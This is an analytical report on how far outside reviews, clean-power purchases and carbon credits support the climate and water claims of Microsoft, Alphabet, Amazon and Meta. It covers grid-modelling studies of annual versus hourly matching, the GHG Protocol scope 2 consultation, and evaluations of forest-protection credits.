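Ernst & Young reviewed schedules of Alphabet's emissions, energy and water for 2025. The firm says it made inquiries, applied analytical procedures, gained an understanding of the systems that collect the data, and performed other procedures it considered necessary. Unlike Deloitte, it doesn't specifically mention comparing figures with underlying records, though that may have been one of the other procedures.

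Alphabet submitted more detail on water than Microsoft did. Its schedules give withdrawal, discharge and consumption at 40 named data-centre locations, and Ernst & Young's conclusion covers the figures for each location as well as the total.

But several of Google's best-known environmental numbers don't appear in the schedules, including the 78% of fresh water that it says it replenished and the 41 Mt of emissions that it says its products helped other people avoid. Google calculated the emissions figure by adding up estimates for each initiative. Ernst & Young gives no conclusion on anything outside the schedules, either in Google's environmental report or in Alphabet's submission to CDP, which collects companies' environmental disclosures.

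Google's schedules also omit the "ambition-based" footprint that it uses to track its climate goal, and contain only the figures calculated under the GHG Protocol's rules. Microsoft did submit the smaller total that it uses for its own goal. Google's schedules also don't show how much of its electricity is carbon-free hour by hour, so neither of Google's two 2030 goals has a reviewed measure of progress.

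### Amazon and Meta

Amazon divides its assurance work between firms. On 21 May 2026, Ernst & Young completed a limited-assurance review of Amazon's scope 1 and market-based scope 2 emissions for 2025. Those emissions total 19.15 Mt, or 24% of Amazon's footprint.

The rest is scope 3, which Apex's *Verification Opinion Declaration* covers for 2024. Apex verified the 2022 figure, 54,977,815 tonnes, at the limited level. Scope 3 depends on many estimates, so the figure's eight digits don't show that it is accurate.

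In a separate statement, Ernst & Young reviewed Amazon's claim to match 100% of its electricity with renewable energy. According to a footnote, Amazon buys unbundled certificates when its wind and solar projects produce less than forecast. Microsoft has mostly stopped using such certificates, but both companies report a 100% match.

Amazon may have the most extensive checks on water restoration. According to AWS, its cloud division, outside experts audit the benefits of individual projects, and a second level of assurance covers the programme as a whole. Amazon's current methodology keeps both levels. The company's own description of this process is weaker evidence than an auditor's published conclusion. Amazon also hired Apex to validate its method for dividing data-centre water use among customers, according to Apex's *Independent Assurance Statement*. That validation is little evidence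 of whether the company restores any water.

Ernst & Young's review of Meta, dated 27 August 2025, covers the figures for 2024. The 45% rise in emissions that Meta announced in November 2026 was for 2025. Meta's market-based scope 1 and 2 emissions and its scope 3 emissions by its own criteria total 8.2 Mt for 2024, and the 11.9 Mt that Clancy reports for 2025 is 45% higher. Under the GHG Protocol's rules for scope 3, the 2024 total would have been 8.3 Mt and the rise 43%. The 11.9 Mt is therefore almost certainly based on Meta's own criteria, and Ernst & Young had reviewed the 2024 figures used as the baseline for the rise.

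Meta is the only one of the four whose review includes carbon removal. Ernst & Young covered 50,000 tonnes of credits from removal projects, slightly more than the 48,826 tonnes that Meta had to neutralise to claim net-zero operations. The firm's limited assurance therefore covers both Meta's emissions and the removals subtracted from them.

The criterion for Meta's credits is mostly administrative. A third party must verify the project under the Verified Carbon Standard, a set of rules for projects that sell credits. A registry must then issue the credits, and Meta must cancel them on a public registry. An accountant can confirm all of this from documents. The third-party verifiers, not the accountant, assess whether the projects removed 50,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air.

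The table sets out which figures Deloitte reviewed at Microsoft and which Ernst & Young reviewed at the other three companies.

| Figure | Microsoft, fiscal 2025 | Alphabet, 2025 | Amazon, 2025 | Meta, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scopes 1 and 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes, market-based | Yes |
| Scope 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Renewable electricity match | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total water use | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
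| Water use by site | No | Yes | No | No |
| Water restored | No | No | No | No |
| Carbon removal credits | No | No | No | Yes |
| Customers' avoided emissions | No | No | No | No |
| Progress against goals | No | No | No | No |

### Rules that the companies wrote

All four reviews cover a claim of 100% renewable electricity. The GHG Protocol has no standard formula for this percentage, so each company wrote its own, and the formulas differ in what they count.

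| Company | Renewable power already on the grid | Certificates bought without the electricity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Counts, with limits | Count under longer contracts |
| Alphabet | Counts | Count if linked to a power purchase agreement |
| Amazon | Counts | Count when its projects fall short |
| Meta | Doesn't count | Count |

An auditor's agreement with Alphabet's calculation can mean very little. The contracts, on-site panels and grid power in its schedule add up to 43,586,600 MWh, exactly the electricity it used. According to a footnote, Alphabet enters only as much contracted power as it needs to maintain the 100% match. Anyone can check that sum, and it matches whenever Alphabet has enough contracts anywhere in the world.

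An auditor can also approve two very different numbers for the same thing. Under the GHG Protocol, emissions from the assets that Meta leases from others came to 24,950 tonnes in 2024. Meta's own criteria let it apply certificates to the electricity that other companies use there, which reduces the figure to 731 tonnes. Ernst & Young reviewed both figures. Meta says in a footnote that these certificates don't necessarily meet the quality criteria that the GHG Protocol sets for scope 2, so the auditor's conclusion on the 731 tonnes is not evidence that the certificates were of good quality.

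Companies can have good reasons to write their own criteria. For example, the older standards don't settle how to count certificates for cleaner aviation fuel, so Microsoft wrote its own rule, drawing on World Economic Forum guidelines, and publishes it next to the result. Accountants must also consider whether criteria are suitable before they accept an engagement, so a company can't have a meaningless rule reviewed, but a rule can be clear enough to audit and still be generous to the company.

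The recognised standards also give companies considerable choice of method. Both Deloitte and Ernst & Young warn that "different but acceptable" methods could give materially different figures. Microsoft, for example, estimates its worldwide workforce's commuting by surveying people at its Puget Sound campus, near Seattle, and scaling up the results. It takes the fuel economy of cars from a report that ends in 2012. For some purchases, it uses emission factors that the British government published in March 2014, adjusted for inflation and exchange rates. Commuting is about 1% of Microsoft's estimated total, so a better method would barely change the footprint, but purchases make up a much larger share.

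### Figures that changed after a review

Studies can't compare assured emissions with true emissions, because nobody knows the true figures. Comparing companies that buy assurance with companies that don't is unreliable, because the first group may have kept better records to begin with. Counting corrections is also ambiguous, since a company that often restates its figures may have had poor data or may be looking harder for mistakes.

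Microsoft has recalculated its water use for every earlier year back to fiscal 2020, partly because better data collection turned up "previously unreported water volumes". The recalculation also uses a newer estimation method, so missing data doesn't explain the whole change. But Apex had given limited assurance on the original 2020 totals for withdrawal, consumption and discharge, and it seems that some water was missing from what it checked.

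This weakness is predictable, because an accountant who selects reported figures and traces them to the records is likely to be good at finding wrong numbers but much worse at finding numbers that nobody entered. In its 2020 statement on Amazon's renewable energy, Apex warned readers not to rely on its work "to detect all errors, omissions or misstatements".

Microsoft found a simpler error in its packaging data, where it had used incorrect specifications to calculate how much of the packaging was recyclable. In both cases, the company says its own staff found the error.

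It has also revised its earlier carbon figures. Five of its eleven scope 3 categories carry notes about adjustments to past years, and those five made up 82% of its scope 3 emissions in fiscal 2024. The reasons include the purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard King, newer data from suppliers and better information about shipping. Such restatements are good practice because a change of method would otherwise look like a change in emissions.

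But Deloitte's earlier reviews don't cover the revised numbers, and neither does Apex's verification of 2020. This affects Microsoft's main climate goal, which is to cut its scope 3 emissions by more than half from a 2020 baseline. By Microsoft's own criteria, the baseline is now 12.3 Mt and the latest figure is 17.4 Mt, an increase of 41%. Deloitte reviewed the 17.4 Mt, but nobody has given assurance on the revised 12.3 Mt. A higher baseline would make the target easier to reach, so it would be sensible for an outsider to check it, though there is no sign that Microsoft adjusted it for that purpose.

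### What the reviews are worth

The reviews are useful. A company that expects an outside firm to ask for records has to keep them and write down its methods in enough detail for someone else to follow. Deloitte tested calculations and compared figures with records, at least for a selection. Both accounting firms work under professional standards, and inventing an electricity total would be much riskier with them involved.

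The documents that accompany a review are useful in themselves. Amazon gives its location-based total in a footnote to the schedule that Ernst & Young reviewed, and Meta's warning about the quality of its certificates comes from the same kind of document. Neither disclosure fits easily into a promotional sustainability report, and the reviews are probably part of the reason both are public.

It is less clear how far the checks extend to physical measurements. In its 2020 statement on Amazon, Apex explained that the reliability of the data depended on meters at each site, whose accuracy it had not addressed. Most of Microsoft's sites don't measure the water they discharge, so the company estimates consumption, and Deloitte's review covers a total that includes those estimates.

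Moving from limited to reasonable assurance would help most where good records exist, such as electricity bills and fuel purchases. It would help less with scope 3, because emissions from making chips and concrete happen in other companies' factories. Capital goods made up two-thirds of Meta's footprint in 2024, and Meta calculated only about 4% of those emissions from data that suppliers had allocated to it. Reasonable assurance could give readers more confidence that Meta had applied its models correctly, but most of the capital goods figure would still be an estimate. Deloitte points out in its statement on Microsoft that gathering enough evidence to support a conclusion doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the figures.

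## Power-system models: whether buying clean electricity cuts emissions

Deloitte and Ernst & Young can confirm that a company holds contracts and certificates for as much clean power as it used. They don't check whether those purchases made any coal or gas plant burn less fuel, and the accounting rules don't require it. Researchers have to simulate the grid with and without the purchases to find out.

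### Sharing out emissions and changing them

Scope 2 accounting divides the emissions that power stations have already produced among electricity customers, by location or by contract. The shares are supposed to add up to the total. Accountants call this approach "attributional". A "consequential" estimate, as GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation* explains, compares total emissions with what they would have been if the customer had not bought clean electricity.

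Suppose a data centre uses a constant 100 MW, or 2,400 MWh a day. Its owner buys the whole output of a solar farm on the same grid, which delivers 300 MW for eight hours a day and nothing for the other sixteen. The farm also produces 2,400 MWh a day, so if every day is alike, the purchase matches 100% of the data centre's daily and annual use. Measured hour by hour, it matches only a third. While the farm is generating, it produces 200 MW more than the data centre needs, which other customers use, and for the rest of the day the data centre runs on power from other generators on the grid.

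If the grid emits 0.4 tonnes per MWh at all times, and unclaimed power has the same rate, the owner can report three different figures:

| Method | MWh a day counted as clean | Tonnes reported per day | Tonnes reported per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location-based | 0 | 960 | 350,400 |
| Market-based, annual matching | 2,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Market-based, hourly matching | 800 | 640 | 233,600 |

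None of the three shows how the purchase changed emissions. Suppose that on this grid, gas plants emitting 0.4 tonnes per MWh meet any extra demand and cut back when extra solar power arrives. The data centre then adds 960 tonnes a day. If the solar farm exists only because of the contract, the contract saves 960 tonnes and the two cancel out. If the developer would have built the farm anyway, the contract saves nothing. If the contract gets the farm built but leads another developer to give up a solar farm half its size, it saves 480 tonnes. In all three cases, the owner reports zero emissions under annual matching and 640 tonnes under hourly matching.

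So the hourly figure doesn't measure impact either. Advocates of hourly matching argue that it changes what buyers pay for. To get from a third to 100%, this owner would need either batteries that can move 1,600 MWh from day to night, plus a backup for cloudy weeks, or a contract with a plant that runs at night. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) gives location-based emissions estimates, and includes a power purchase agreement only if an outsider can verify that generation and use happen at the same time.

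### Certificates and corporate targets

The weakest purchases are certificates bought without the electricity. In 2022, Bjørn, Matthews and colleagues estimated how much these certificates overstate companies' emissions cuts, using data sent to CDP by 115 companies whose climate targets the Science Based Targets initiative had approved. The companies reported a 31% cut in emissions from purchased energy between 2015 and 2019. When the researchers discounted certificates that had probably added no renewable power, and kept those from power purchase agreements, the cut shrank to about 10%. Most of that 10% came from grids becoming cleaner.

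If the companies carried on in the same way, they could report emissions falling 7.2% a year while their real emissions fell 3.6%, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Firms inflate green energy claims*. Concordia University and Canada's natural sciences research council funded the work.

This recalculation of company accounts depends on earlier research about grids, which suggests that certificate prices are too low and too uncertain to influence investment. For example, a company in a coal-heavy European country can buy cheap certificates from an old Norwegian dam without changing how much electricity the dam generates.

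A follow-up, *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets* (Bjørn, Lund and Brander, 2025), applied three possible restrictions to 206 companies. A certificate would count only if it came from a nearby, recently built plant through a power purchase agreement. The companies' combined cut in scope 2 emissions fell only from 21% to 17%, but the share of them behind on their targets rose from 28% to 50%. The combined cut probably changed so little partly because the restrictions also remove certificates from the starting year. A few companies had been replacing doubtful certificates with better ones, as Microsoft did later, and they would look better under the stricter rules.

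### New plants, matched by the year or by the hour

A long contract with a new wind or solar farm ought to do more, and Bjørn and colleagues treated such contracts as effective. Xu, Ricks and colleagues tested them on the western United States in *System-level Impacts of Voluntary Carbon-free Electricity Procurement Strategies*, and their results were much less encouraging.

The researchers used GenX, a capacity expansion model, to find the cheapest set of power plants, batteries and transmission lines that could meet demand in 2030 within engineering limits and under existing state and federal policies. They first ran it with no voluntary buying. They then ran it with customers who make up 10% or 25% of a region's commercial and industrial demand signed up to buy clean power from new plants in that region, which was either California or Wyoming and Colorado together. The 10% case for California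 comes to about 19 million MWh a year, roughly half of what Microsoft uses worldwide.

Annual matching had almost no effect on emissions. Buyers chose the cheapest source, which was solar in California and wind in Wyoming and Colorado. The extra solar farms lowered electricity prices in the sunniest hours, when other solar farms were also selling, so other developers built fewer solar farms. Gas and coal plants ran much as before. In most cases the buyers paid no premium, which makes sense if they had contracted for plants that would have made money without them.

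Hourly matching reduced emissions because buyers had to cover the hours when sun and wind are weak and fossil plants would normally run. In California, it cut emissions by more than the roughly 0.25 tonnes per MWh that removing the buyers' demand would have cut. In Wyoming and Colorado, it cut at least 0.2 tonnes per MWh, while removing the demand would have cut more than 0.4.

Hourly matching also cost more. With today's technology, the premium in California reached $27 per MWh, compared with a wholesale cost of about $34. In Wyoming and Colorado, where the wind is better, a full match cost an extra $6 to $15 per MWh. At a premium of $20 per MWh, matching all of Microsoft's 37.0 million MWh would add about $740 million a year, though this estimate is crude because it applies one premium worldwide.

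Riepin and Brown (2024) studied a similar question for Europe and found more favourable results for annual matching. They modelled the whole European grid and let 10% of commercial and industrial demand in Ireland, western Denmark, Germany or Poland buy from new local plants. In Germany in 2025, annual matching cut national power emissions by 11.1 Mt and strict hourly matching by up to 14 Mt. In Ireland, annual matching left 17% of the buyers' demand without carbon-free power in the hour of use. Hourly matching cut emissions there more than annual matching did once the hourly target passed about 85%.

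EPRI, a research institute that electricity companies largely fund, has its own model of the United States. Annual matching achieved 13–38% of the reductions from hourly matching, according to EPRI's *System Effects of 24/7 Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement*. The results line up like this:

| Study and grid | Cut from annual matching, as a share of the cut from full hourly matching |
| --- | --- |
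| Xu and colleagues, western US, 2030 | About zero |
| EPRI, United States | 13–38% |
| Riepin and Brown, Ireland, 2030 | About half |
| Riepin and Brown, Germany, 2025 | About 80% |

The modellers agree that hourly matching cuts emissions more when buyers aim to match a larger share of their demand, and that the last few percentage points cost the most. Riepin and Brown found that Irish buyers could match 90–95% of their demand hour by hour for little more than the cost of annual matching. A 98% match cost 54% more than annual matching, and the final 2% more than doubled the bill. A full match cost only 42% more than annual matching with long-duration storage, and 15% more with new kinds of power plant that can run at any hour. Both teams argue that buyers who pay for these technologies early would help make them cheaper for everybody.

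### Why the models disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what else is adding clean power to the grid. Many American states require utilities to hold certificates for a share of their supply. In Xu and colleagues' model, federal subsidies make wind and solar so cheap that developers build more than the states require. Answering questions at ESIG's 2023 webinar *System-Level Impacts of Voluntary Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement Strategies*, the researchers put state demand for certificates at around 34% of western electricity use and supply at 43%. A company that buys certificates from this surplus doesn't cause any new clean power to be built.

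Xu and colleagues added a rule that 80% of western power must be carbon-free, which is more than the 74% the market would deliver. With this rule, the glut disappeared, and annual matching cut emissions for $10–40 a tonne and hourly matching for $20–100. Riepin and Brown's European buyers seem to be in a similar position, because each country in their model must meet its own national plan and voluntary purchases appear to be added on top of it.

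*System Effects of Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement* (Bistline, Blanford and colleagues, 2025), which used EPRI's model, found that tighter emissions policies or larger subsidies can reduce what a voluntary purchase adds. The effect probably depends on the kind of policy. If the law sets a minimum share of clean power, a company can add to it by buying certificates so that utilities can't count them toward the minimum. Under an emissions cap, a purchase that idles one gas plant can free its permits for another. Congress cut back subsidies for wind and solar in 2025, so fewer projects may now be profitable without a corporate customer. That would make even annual contracts more useful than Xu and colleagues calculated.

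The effect of annual matching also depends on the share of demand that participates. When Xu and colleagues raised participation in California to 50% or 100% of commercial and industrial demand, annual matching did reduce emissions, though by less than half as much as removing the demand. A small group of buyers can contract with plants that would have been built anyway, but a large enough group needs more electricity than those plants can supply.

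In *Greenhouse Gases Resulting from Grid-Connected Electricity Demand*, Dunkle Werner and Levinson (2025) examine power that meets three conditions, often called the "three pillars": it comes from nearby, from the same hour and from a newly built plant. On federal projections, carbon-free plants less than two years old will supply about 7% of American electricity in 2030 even if nobody asks for such power. That is roughly 300 million MWh, more than three times what Microsoft and Alphabet now use worldwide. Until demand exceeds that supply, a buyer who meets all three conditions is mostly claiming power that would have been generated anyway. Dunkle Werner and Levinson estimate that such a buyer's electricity still causes 69–100% of the emissions that anyone else's does.

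They also point out that some modellers assume every new plant is additional, meaning that it wouldn't exist without the buyer. Those modellers naturally find that electricity from new plants causes no emissions. Xu and colleagues avoid this mistake, since other developers in their model can respond by building less. But Dunkle Werner and Levinson don't model how the grid would respond to a large wave of new clean demand, and they accept that their figures may not hold in that case. AI companies are adding demand very quickly, so in some regions qualifying power may already be getting scarce.

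Other buyers can also cancel out the emissions benefit of a purchase. *Carbon-Aware Data Center Workload Allocation* (2026) describes how a data-centre operator can contract for more power from a low-emission plant and displace an existing customer, who moves to a dirtier plant. The operator's reported emissions fall and the other customer's rise, but the power stations run as before. This reshuffling is easiest with plants that are already running. Microsoft's deal to support the restart of the Crane nuclear plant is more plausibly additional, because the plant was shut and had no customers to displace. But another buyer might have paid for the restart, given the technology industry's high demand for electricity.

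Details of the matching rule also change the results. Xu and colleagues capped the surplus power that buyers matching every hour of demand could sell at 20% of that demand. Without the cap, buyers in Wyoming and Colorado bought more than five times as much power as they used, nearly all of it wind, and sold the rest. This crowded out other wind farms, and the emissions savings almost disappeared. A rule that only requires matching in every hour wouldn't prevent this. Costs vary even more than emissions. Bistline and colleagues put the premium for carbon-free power at $11–63 per MWh nationally and $1–130 across regions, depending on the scenario.

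A more basic objection to all these simulations is that GenX represents a well-functioning competitive market, in which developers build any plant that would pay for itself. Real developers often can't borrow until a customer has signed a long contract. Where that is true, a contract can get a plant built even when the model assumes it would be built anyway, and annual matching does more than Xu and colleagues allow. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2025) also cautioned that such models have important limitations when they suggest that voluntary buying has little or no impact.

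Corporate buyers prefer to cite how much clean capacity they have contracted. Companies with climate goals signed contracts for close to 128 gigawatts in the United States between 2014 and November 2025, according to figures from the Clean Energy Buyers Association, a trade group, in Trellis' *What's next for new rules on power supply emissions* (2026). It would be surprising if none of that capacity were additional. But the total doesn't show how much of it would have been built without the contracts, so neither the total nor the models settle how much annual matching has cut emissions.

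### Buying where the grid is dirtiest

Another strategy, emissions matching, aims to match tonnes of emissions instead of megawatt-hours. A buyer estimates the emissions that its own demand causes, then buys enough clean power, anywhere, to prevent the same amount. The data centre in the example causes 960 tonnes a day. If its owner bought solar power on a coal-heavy grid, where each MWh displaces 0.9 tonnes, it would need only about 1,067 MWh a day instead of 2,400. The strategy is appealing because solar panels should prevent more emissions among coal plants than in a region that already has a lot of solar power.

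The calculation normally uses short-run marginal emission rates, which estimate how much emissions from existing power stations would change if demand changed slightly. These rates don't account for plants that developers will later build or close. A 2021 study by He and others, cited by Xu and colleagues, compared all three strategies and found that emissions matching cut emissions at the lowest cost per tonne, but it assumed fixed marginal rates. When Xu and colleagues let developers respond in their model, emissions matching did no better than annual matching. Buyers again chose the cheapest local wind or solar and displaced other people's wind and solar projects.

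That test was a little unfair to the strategy because, to keep the comparison simple, Xu and colleagues made every buyer purchase locally. This rules out the distant, dirty grids that are the main reason to try it. EPRI's *System Impacts of 24/7 Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement and "Emissionality" Strategies* did compare regions. It found that the emissions displaced by new clean power vary enormously from place to place, but that the regions with the dirtiest grids today aren't always the best places to buy. The ranking changes depending on whether it is based on historical averages, short-run rates or long-run rates. Buying far away may well be the most effective use of the money, but a buyer who wants to prove it needs a forecast of what will get built there, and the best place to buy varies with the forecast.

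Amazon, Meta, Salesforce and General Motors have backed emissions matching through the Emissions First Partnership. Amazon has announced plans to estimate the emissions from its electricity by working with the federal laboratory whose projections Dunkle Werner and Levinson used. WattTime, a nonprofit that supplies grid emissions data, also campaigns for this kind of accounting.

Google and Microsoft chose hourly matching as their long-term goal. Each company's preferred method suits the way it buys power, so none of them is a neutral judge of which works best. But Google and Microsoft at least chose the stricter standard, since hourly matching normally costs more and produces a higher reported footprint.

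### The revision of the scope 2 rules

The GHG Protocol began revising its 2015 scope 2 guidance in 2022. A working group of about 45 specialists drafted the changes, and the Protocol's Independent Standards Board approved them for public comment in July 2025. The proposal keeps both accounting methods and tightens the market-based one.

Under the current rules, a company should match certificates to its electricity use "as close as possible" in time and buy them from the same market. In practice, companies use certificates from any time in the same year and from anywhere in a market that can be as large as the European Union or the United States and Canada together. Under the proposal, a large organisation could count a certificate only against power it used in the same hour. The plant that generated the certified electricity would also have to be located where it could plausibly deliver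 power to the buyer, a condition known as deliverability.

Supporters of the deliverability rule pointed out to the Protocol that Norway sells the rest of Europe certificates for several times as much electricity as its cables could carry there. They also noted that Texas supplies a disproportionate share of the clean power that American companies buy voluntarily, although its grid has few connections to other states.

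For hourly matching, buyers would ideally use granular certificates, which record the hour of generation as well as the year. At least ten jurisdictions have pilots or data services, but most registries don't yet issue the certificates. Companies without hourly data could estimate their hourly use from standard load profiles, or spread their annual use evenly over every hour. Spreading it evenly would distort a shop's accounts more than a data centre's, since data centres run day and night. Smaller organisations would be exempt, and a legacy clause could protect existing contracts.

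Where no residual mix exists, the proposal would also stop companies from applying the ordinary grid average to electricity their contracts don't cover, as Alphabet and Microsoft now do outside Europe. They would have to use an emission rate for fossil-fuelled power instead, which would raise their reported emissions.

The draft doesn't require the plants to be new, whereas the European Union's 2023 rules for clean hydrogen count only plants that began operating in the previous three years. This is a gap, because a company could meet the Protocol's hourly and local conditions with power from an old dam or nuclear plant nearby. The Protocol responds that an inventory should share out emissions accurately, and that companies should report estimates of impact separately. A different working group is writing rules for those estimates.

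WattTime opposed the proposal and offered companies a tool for drafting comments. WattTime's *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Revision* refers to an "overwhelming body of academic research" that finds the new requirements would have little, if any, effect on the climate. This is hard to reconcile with Xu and colleagues, Riepin and Brown, and EPRI, who all found that strict hourly matching cuts emissions by more than annual matching. But they modelled buyers who had to use new plants, so WattTime's claim is more plausible for the rule as drafted than for hourly matching in general.

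The Clean Energy Buyers Association also objected to mandatory hourly matching. Bob Redlinger, who works on energy and sustainability at Apple, said at a webinar that the rule and its narrow boundaries "could actually slow the progress of decarbonization", because some companies would find clean power too complicated or expensive to buy and would stop. The models can't rule this out. Xu and colleagues fix the number of participating buyers in advance, so a rule that drives half of them away looks as effective per megawatt-hour as one that keeps them all.

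By contrast, specialists at a Swiss university argued in *Comments on the GHG Protocol Scope 2 Revision* that matching clean electricity purchases to consumption more closely in time and place is necessary to reach fully renewable grids. They expect it to help most where wind and solar already supply a large share of electricity and further progress might stall. The association of European grid operators also supports both conditions.

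The consultation ran from 20 October 2025 to 31 January 2026 and drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries, according to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026). Support for hourly matching was low. The detailed results in GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026) show who was for it and who was against:

| Respondents who rated hourly matching | Number | Support | Low or no support |
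| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 909 | 22% | 70% |
| Companies | 429 | 12% | 82% |
| Industry groups | 76 | 12% | 82% |
| Energy suppliers and utilities | 81 | 26% | 62% |
| Non-profit organisations | 71 | 49% | 45% |
| Academics | 31 | 48% | 45% |
| Data and software providers | 21 | 81% | 19% |

Companies would have to pay for the change and would mostly report higher emissions because of it, while data providers would gain customers, so neither group's response is surprising. The even split among academics and non-profit organisations is more informative, and is consistent with the state of the evidence. Deliverability had somewhat more support, with 30% in favour and 59% expressing low or no support. Most respondents (76%) favoured exempting smaller organisations. The most commonly suggested threshold was 50,000 MWh a year, and Microsoft uses more than 700 times that.

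Opponents most often said that a strict rule would discourage companies from buying clean power at all, and that data and audits would cost too much. Most also wanted hourly matching to be optional. Among supporters, 96% said the change would better reflect how grids work and would stop companies from claiming solar power at night, as the owner in the example does.

In July 2026 the Independent Standards Board decided not to proceed with the single method it had put out for comment. It called for more work on several market-based reporting approaches that reflect "different theories of change", and sent the open questions back to the working group. One theory is that easy rules bring in more buyers and more money, and the other is that strict rules direct the money to better projects. A standard that allowed both approaches would let Google and Amazon each report in the way that suits its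 purchases, but would make the two companies harder to compare.

Before the consultation, the Protocol expected to publish the final standard in late 2027 and phase it in over several years. Under that timetable and a legacy clause for existing contracts, Microsoft, Google and Meta could still be counting much of their clean electricity under the 2015 rules when their 2030 deadlines arrive.

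## Evaluations of carbon credits and carbon removal

Clean-power contracts cover only electricity. A company that wants to call itself carbon neutral or carbon negative has to use carbon credits to cancel the emissions it can't cut, so its claim can be no more reliable than those credits. Researchers have compared many credits for avoided emissions with actual outcomes and mostly found that the credits overstated the reductions. There is much less evidence on credits for carbon removal, which the companies now favour.

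### How a credit comes into being

A project developer, such as a firm that wants to protect a forest, first chooses a methodology from a crediting programme. The nonprofit Verra runs one of the largest programmes, the Verified Carbon Standard. The methodology tells the developer how to estimate the baseline, which is the emissions expected without the project. An outside auditor checks the plan, and the programme registers the project.

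The developer then monitors the project, using satellite images and sample plots if it is a forest. The number of credits is the baseline minus the observed emissions, with some deductions. One deduction is for leakage, which occurs when loggers kept out of one forest move to another. The programme also holds back some credits in a "buffer pool" as insurance against fire or later felling. After another audit, the programme issues the credits in a public registry. A buyer who wants to count a credit against its own emissions "retires" it there, so that nobody can use it again.

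Most of these steps leave records that an outsider can check. The baseline is harder to check because it is a counterfactual.

Suppose a developer protects 100,000 hectares of forest, and clearing one hectare would release 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A nearby reference area has been losing 1% of its forest a year, so the developer forecasts that the project forest would lose 1,000 hectares a year without protection. Satellite images later show that farmers cleared 300 hectares in the project's first year. Ignoring deductions, the programme issues credits for the other 700 hectares. The table compares this with what the developer would have earned if the baseline had been the loss in similar, unprotected forests over the same year.

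| Baseline | Expected clearing (ha) | Observed clearing (ha) | Credits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's forecast, 1% | 1,000 | 300 | 280,000 |
| Similar forests lost 0.4% | 400 | 300 | 40,000 |
| Similar forests lost 0.3% | 300 | 300 | 0 |

In the last row the project changed nothing, but a company could still retire all 280,000 credits from the first row and subtract them from its footprint.

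According to Climate Home News (2025), Verra suspended the Kariba project in Zimbabwe in 2023 after an investigation by *The New Yorker*, and concluded nearly two years later that 57% of the project's almost 27 million credits were excess. The reference area had lost far less forest than the developers had predicted.

### Comparing protected forests with unprotected ones

In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, West, Wunder and colleagues (2023) tested whether inflated baselines were common. They studied 27 projects for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation (REDD+) in Peru, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania, Zambia and Cambodia, all certified under Verra's standard.

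The study compared each project site with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of unprotected areas whose forest loss had followed a similar path before the project began. If the control lost more forest than the site after the project began, the difference is an estimate of how much forest loss the project prevented. The study excluded five of the 31 sites because their controls were a poor match.

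Only six of the remaining 26 sites showed some evidence of less deforestation than their controls. In Peru, where results were best, the projects had assumed that an average of 3,661 hectares of forest a year would be lost without them. The researchers estimated the average saving at 686 hectares, or 1,269 with a different set of controls. Eighteen projects had published enough about their baselines for the researchers to convert the results into credits. By their own forecasts, these projects could have generated up to 89 million credits by 2020, but the researchers judged only 5.5 million (6.2%) likely to be real. Buyers had already used at least 14.6 million. Mongabay (2023) reported that the version published in *Science* reached nearly the same result, with about 94% of the credits not real.

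Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, called for the assessment to be retracted or heavily revised. Several of them worked for Space Intelligence, a company that maps forests from satellite data, and one listed a Verra advisory group as an affiliation. Some of their points are still good. For a rainforest project in Congo, three of the four control areas were savanna woodland, and none had logging concessions, although the project area was a logging concession. When Mitchard and colleagues removed one filter from the matching procedure, the result reversed for seven sites. They also objected to the satellite dataset, which misses so much clearing in dry African forests that it could hide 89% of a project's benefit.

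They also found arithmetic errors. West and colleagues had compared their estimates with the 89 million credits that projects forecast, but the projects had issued only about 65 million. Correcting this and a second mistake raised the share of real credits from 6.1% to 9.8%, which is still very low. The poor matches are a more serious problem, and they make the estimate for any single project unreliable.

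Verra objected more broadly that project developers choose forests under acute threat, and that a statistical control can't capture local threats such as a planned road or a land dispute. If so, the controls would be safer than the project sites, and the researchers would underestimate how much forest the projects saved.

Researchers can partly test whether a hidden local factor explains the gap between the avoided deforestation that projects claim and what independent estimates find. In *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) compared 36 projects with plots matched on slope, elevation, remoteness and earlier forest damage. The 23 projects with comparable records had claimed 3.9 times as much avoided deforestation as the researchers estimated, although five projects had claimed less than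 they achieved. Remoteness was the strongest factor the researchers could measure. A hidden factor just as strong would still leave 13 of the 23 projects short of their claims, and one three times as strong would leave six. Nobody has identified a factor that strong.

Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, combined six evaluations covering 44 projects. They concluded that 36 of the 44 had slowed deforestation, though the effect was statistically clear for only 12. Overall, the projects had claimed 10.7 times more avoided deforestation than the evaluations supported. Without nine very large issuers, the ratio falls to about four.

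They also looked at why. In 17 projects that had published maps, the reference areas were easier to reach and less forested than the project forests. One reference area in Peru was on average about 14 hours' travel from the nearest healthcare, the researchers' measure of remoteness, compared with more than 25 hours for the project forest. Farmers clear accessible land first, so the reference areas were bound to exaggerate the threat to the project forests. The developers' forecasting models seem to have exaggerated it further, although the researchers are much less certain about how much.

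Swinfield and colleagues also tested the objection that poor satellite data created the over-crediting. A widely used global dataset detected more clearing inside the projects than the developers' own maps did, so the general objection looks wrong. But this was not the dataset that Mitchard and colleagues had criticised, so their complaint about West's data stands.

| Evaluation of forest protection | Projects | Share of claimed benefit judged real |
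| --- | --- | --- |
| West and colleagues, preprint | 18 | 6% |
| Tang and colleagues, 2025 | 48 | About 13% |
| Swinfield and colleagues, 2026 | 44 | About 9% overall, about a quarter for a typical project |
| Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues, 2026 | 23 | About 26% |

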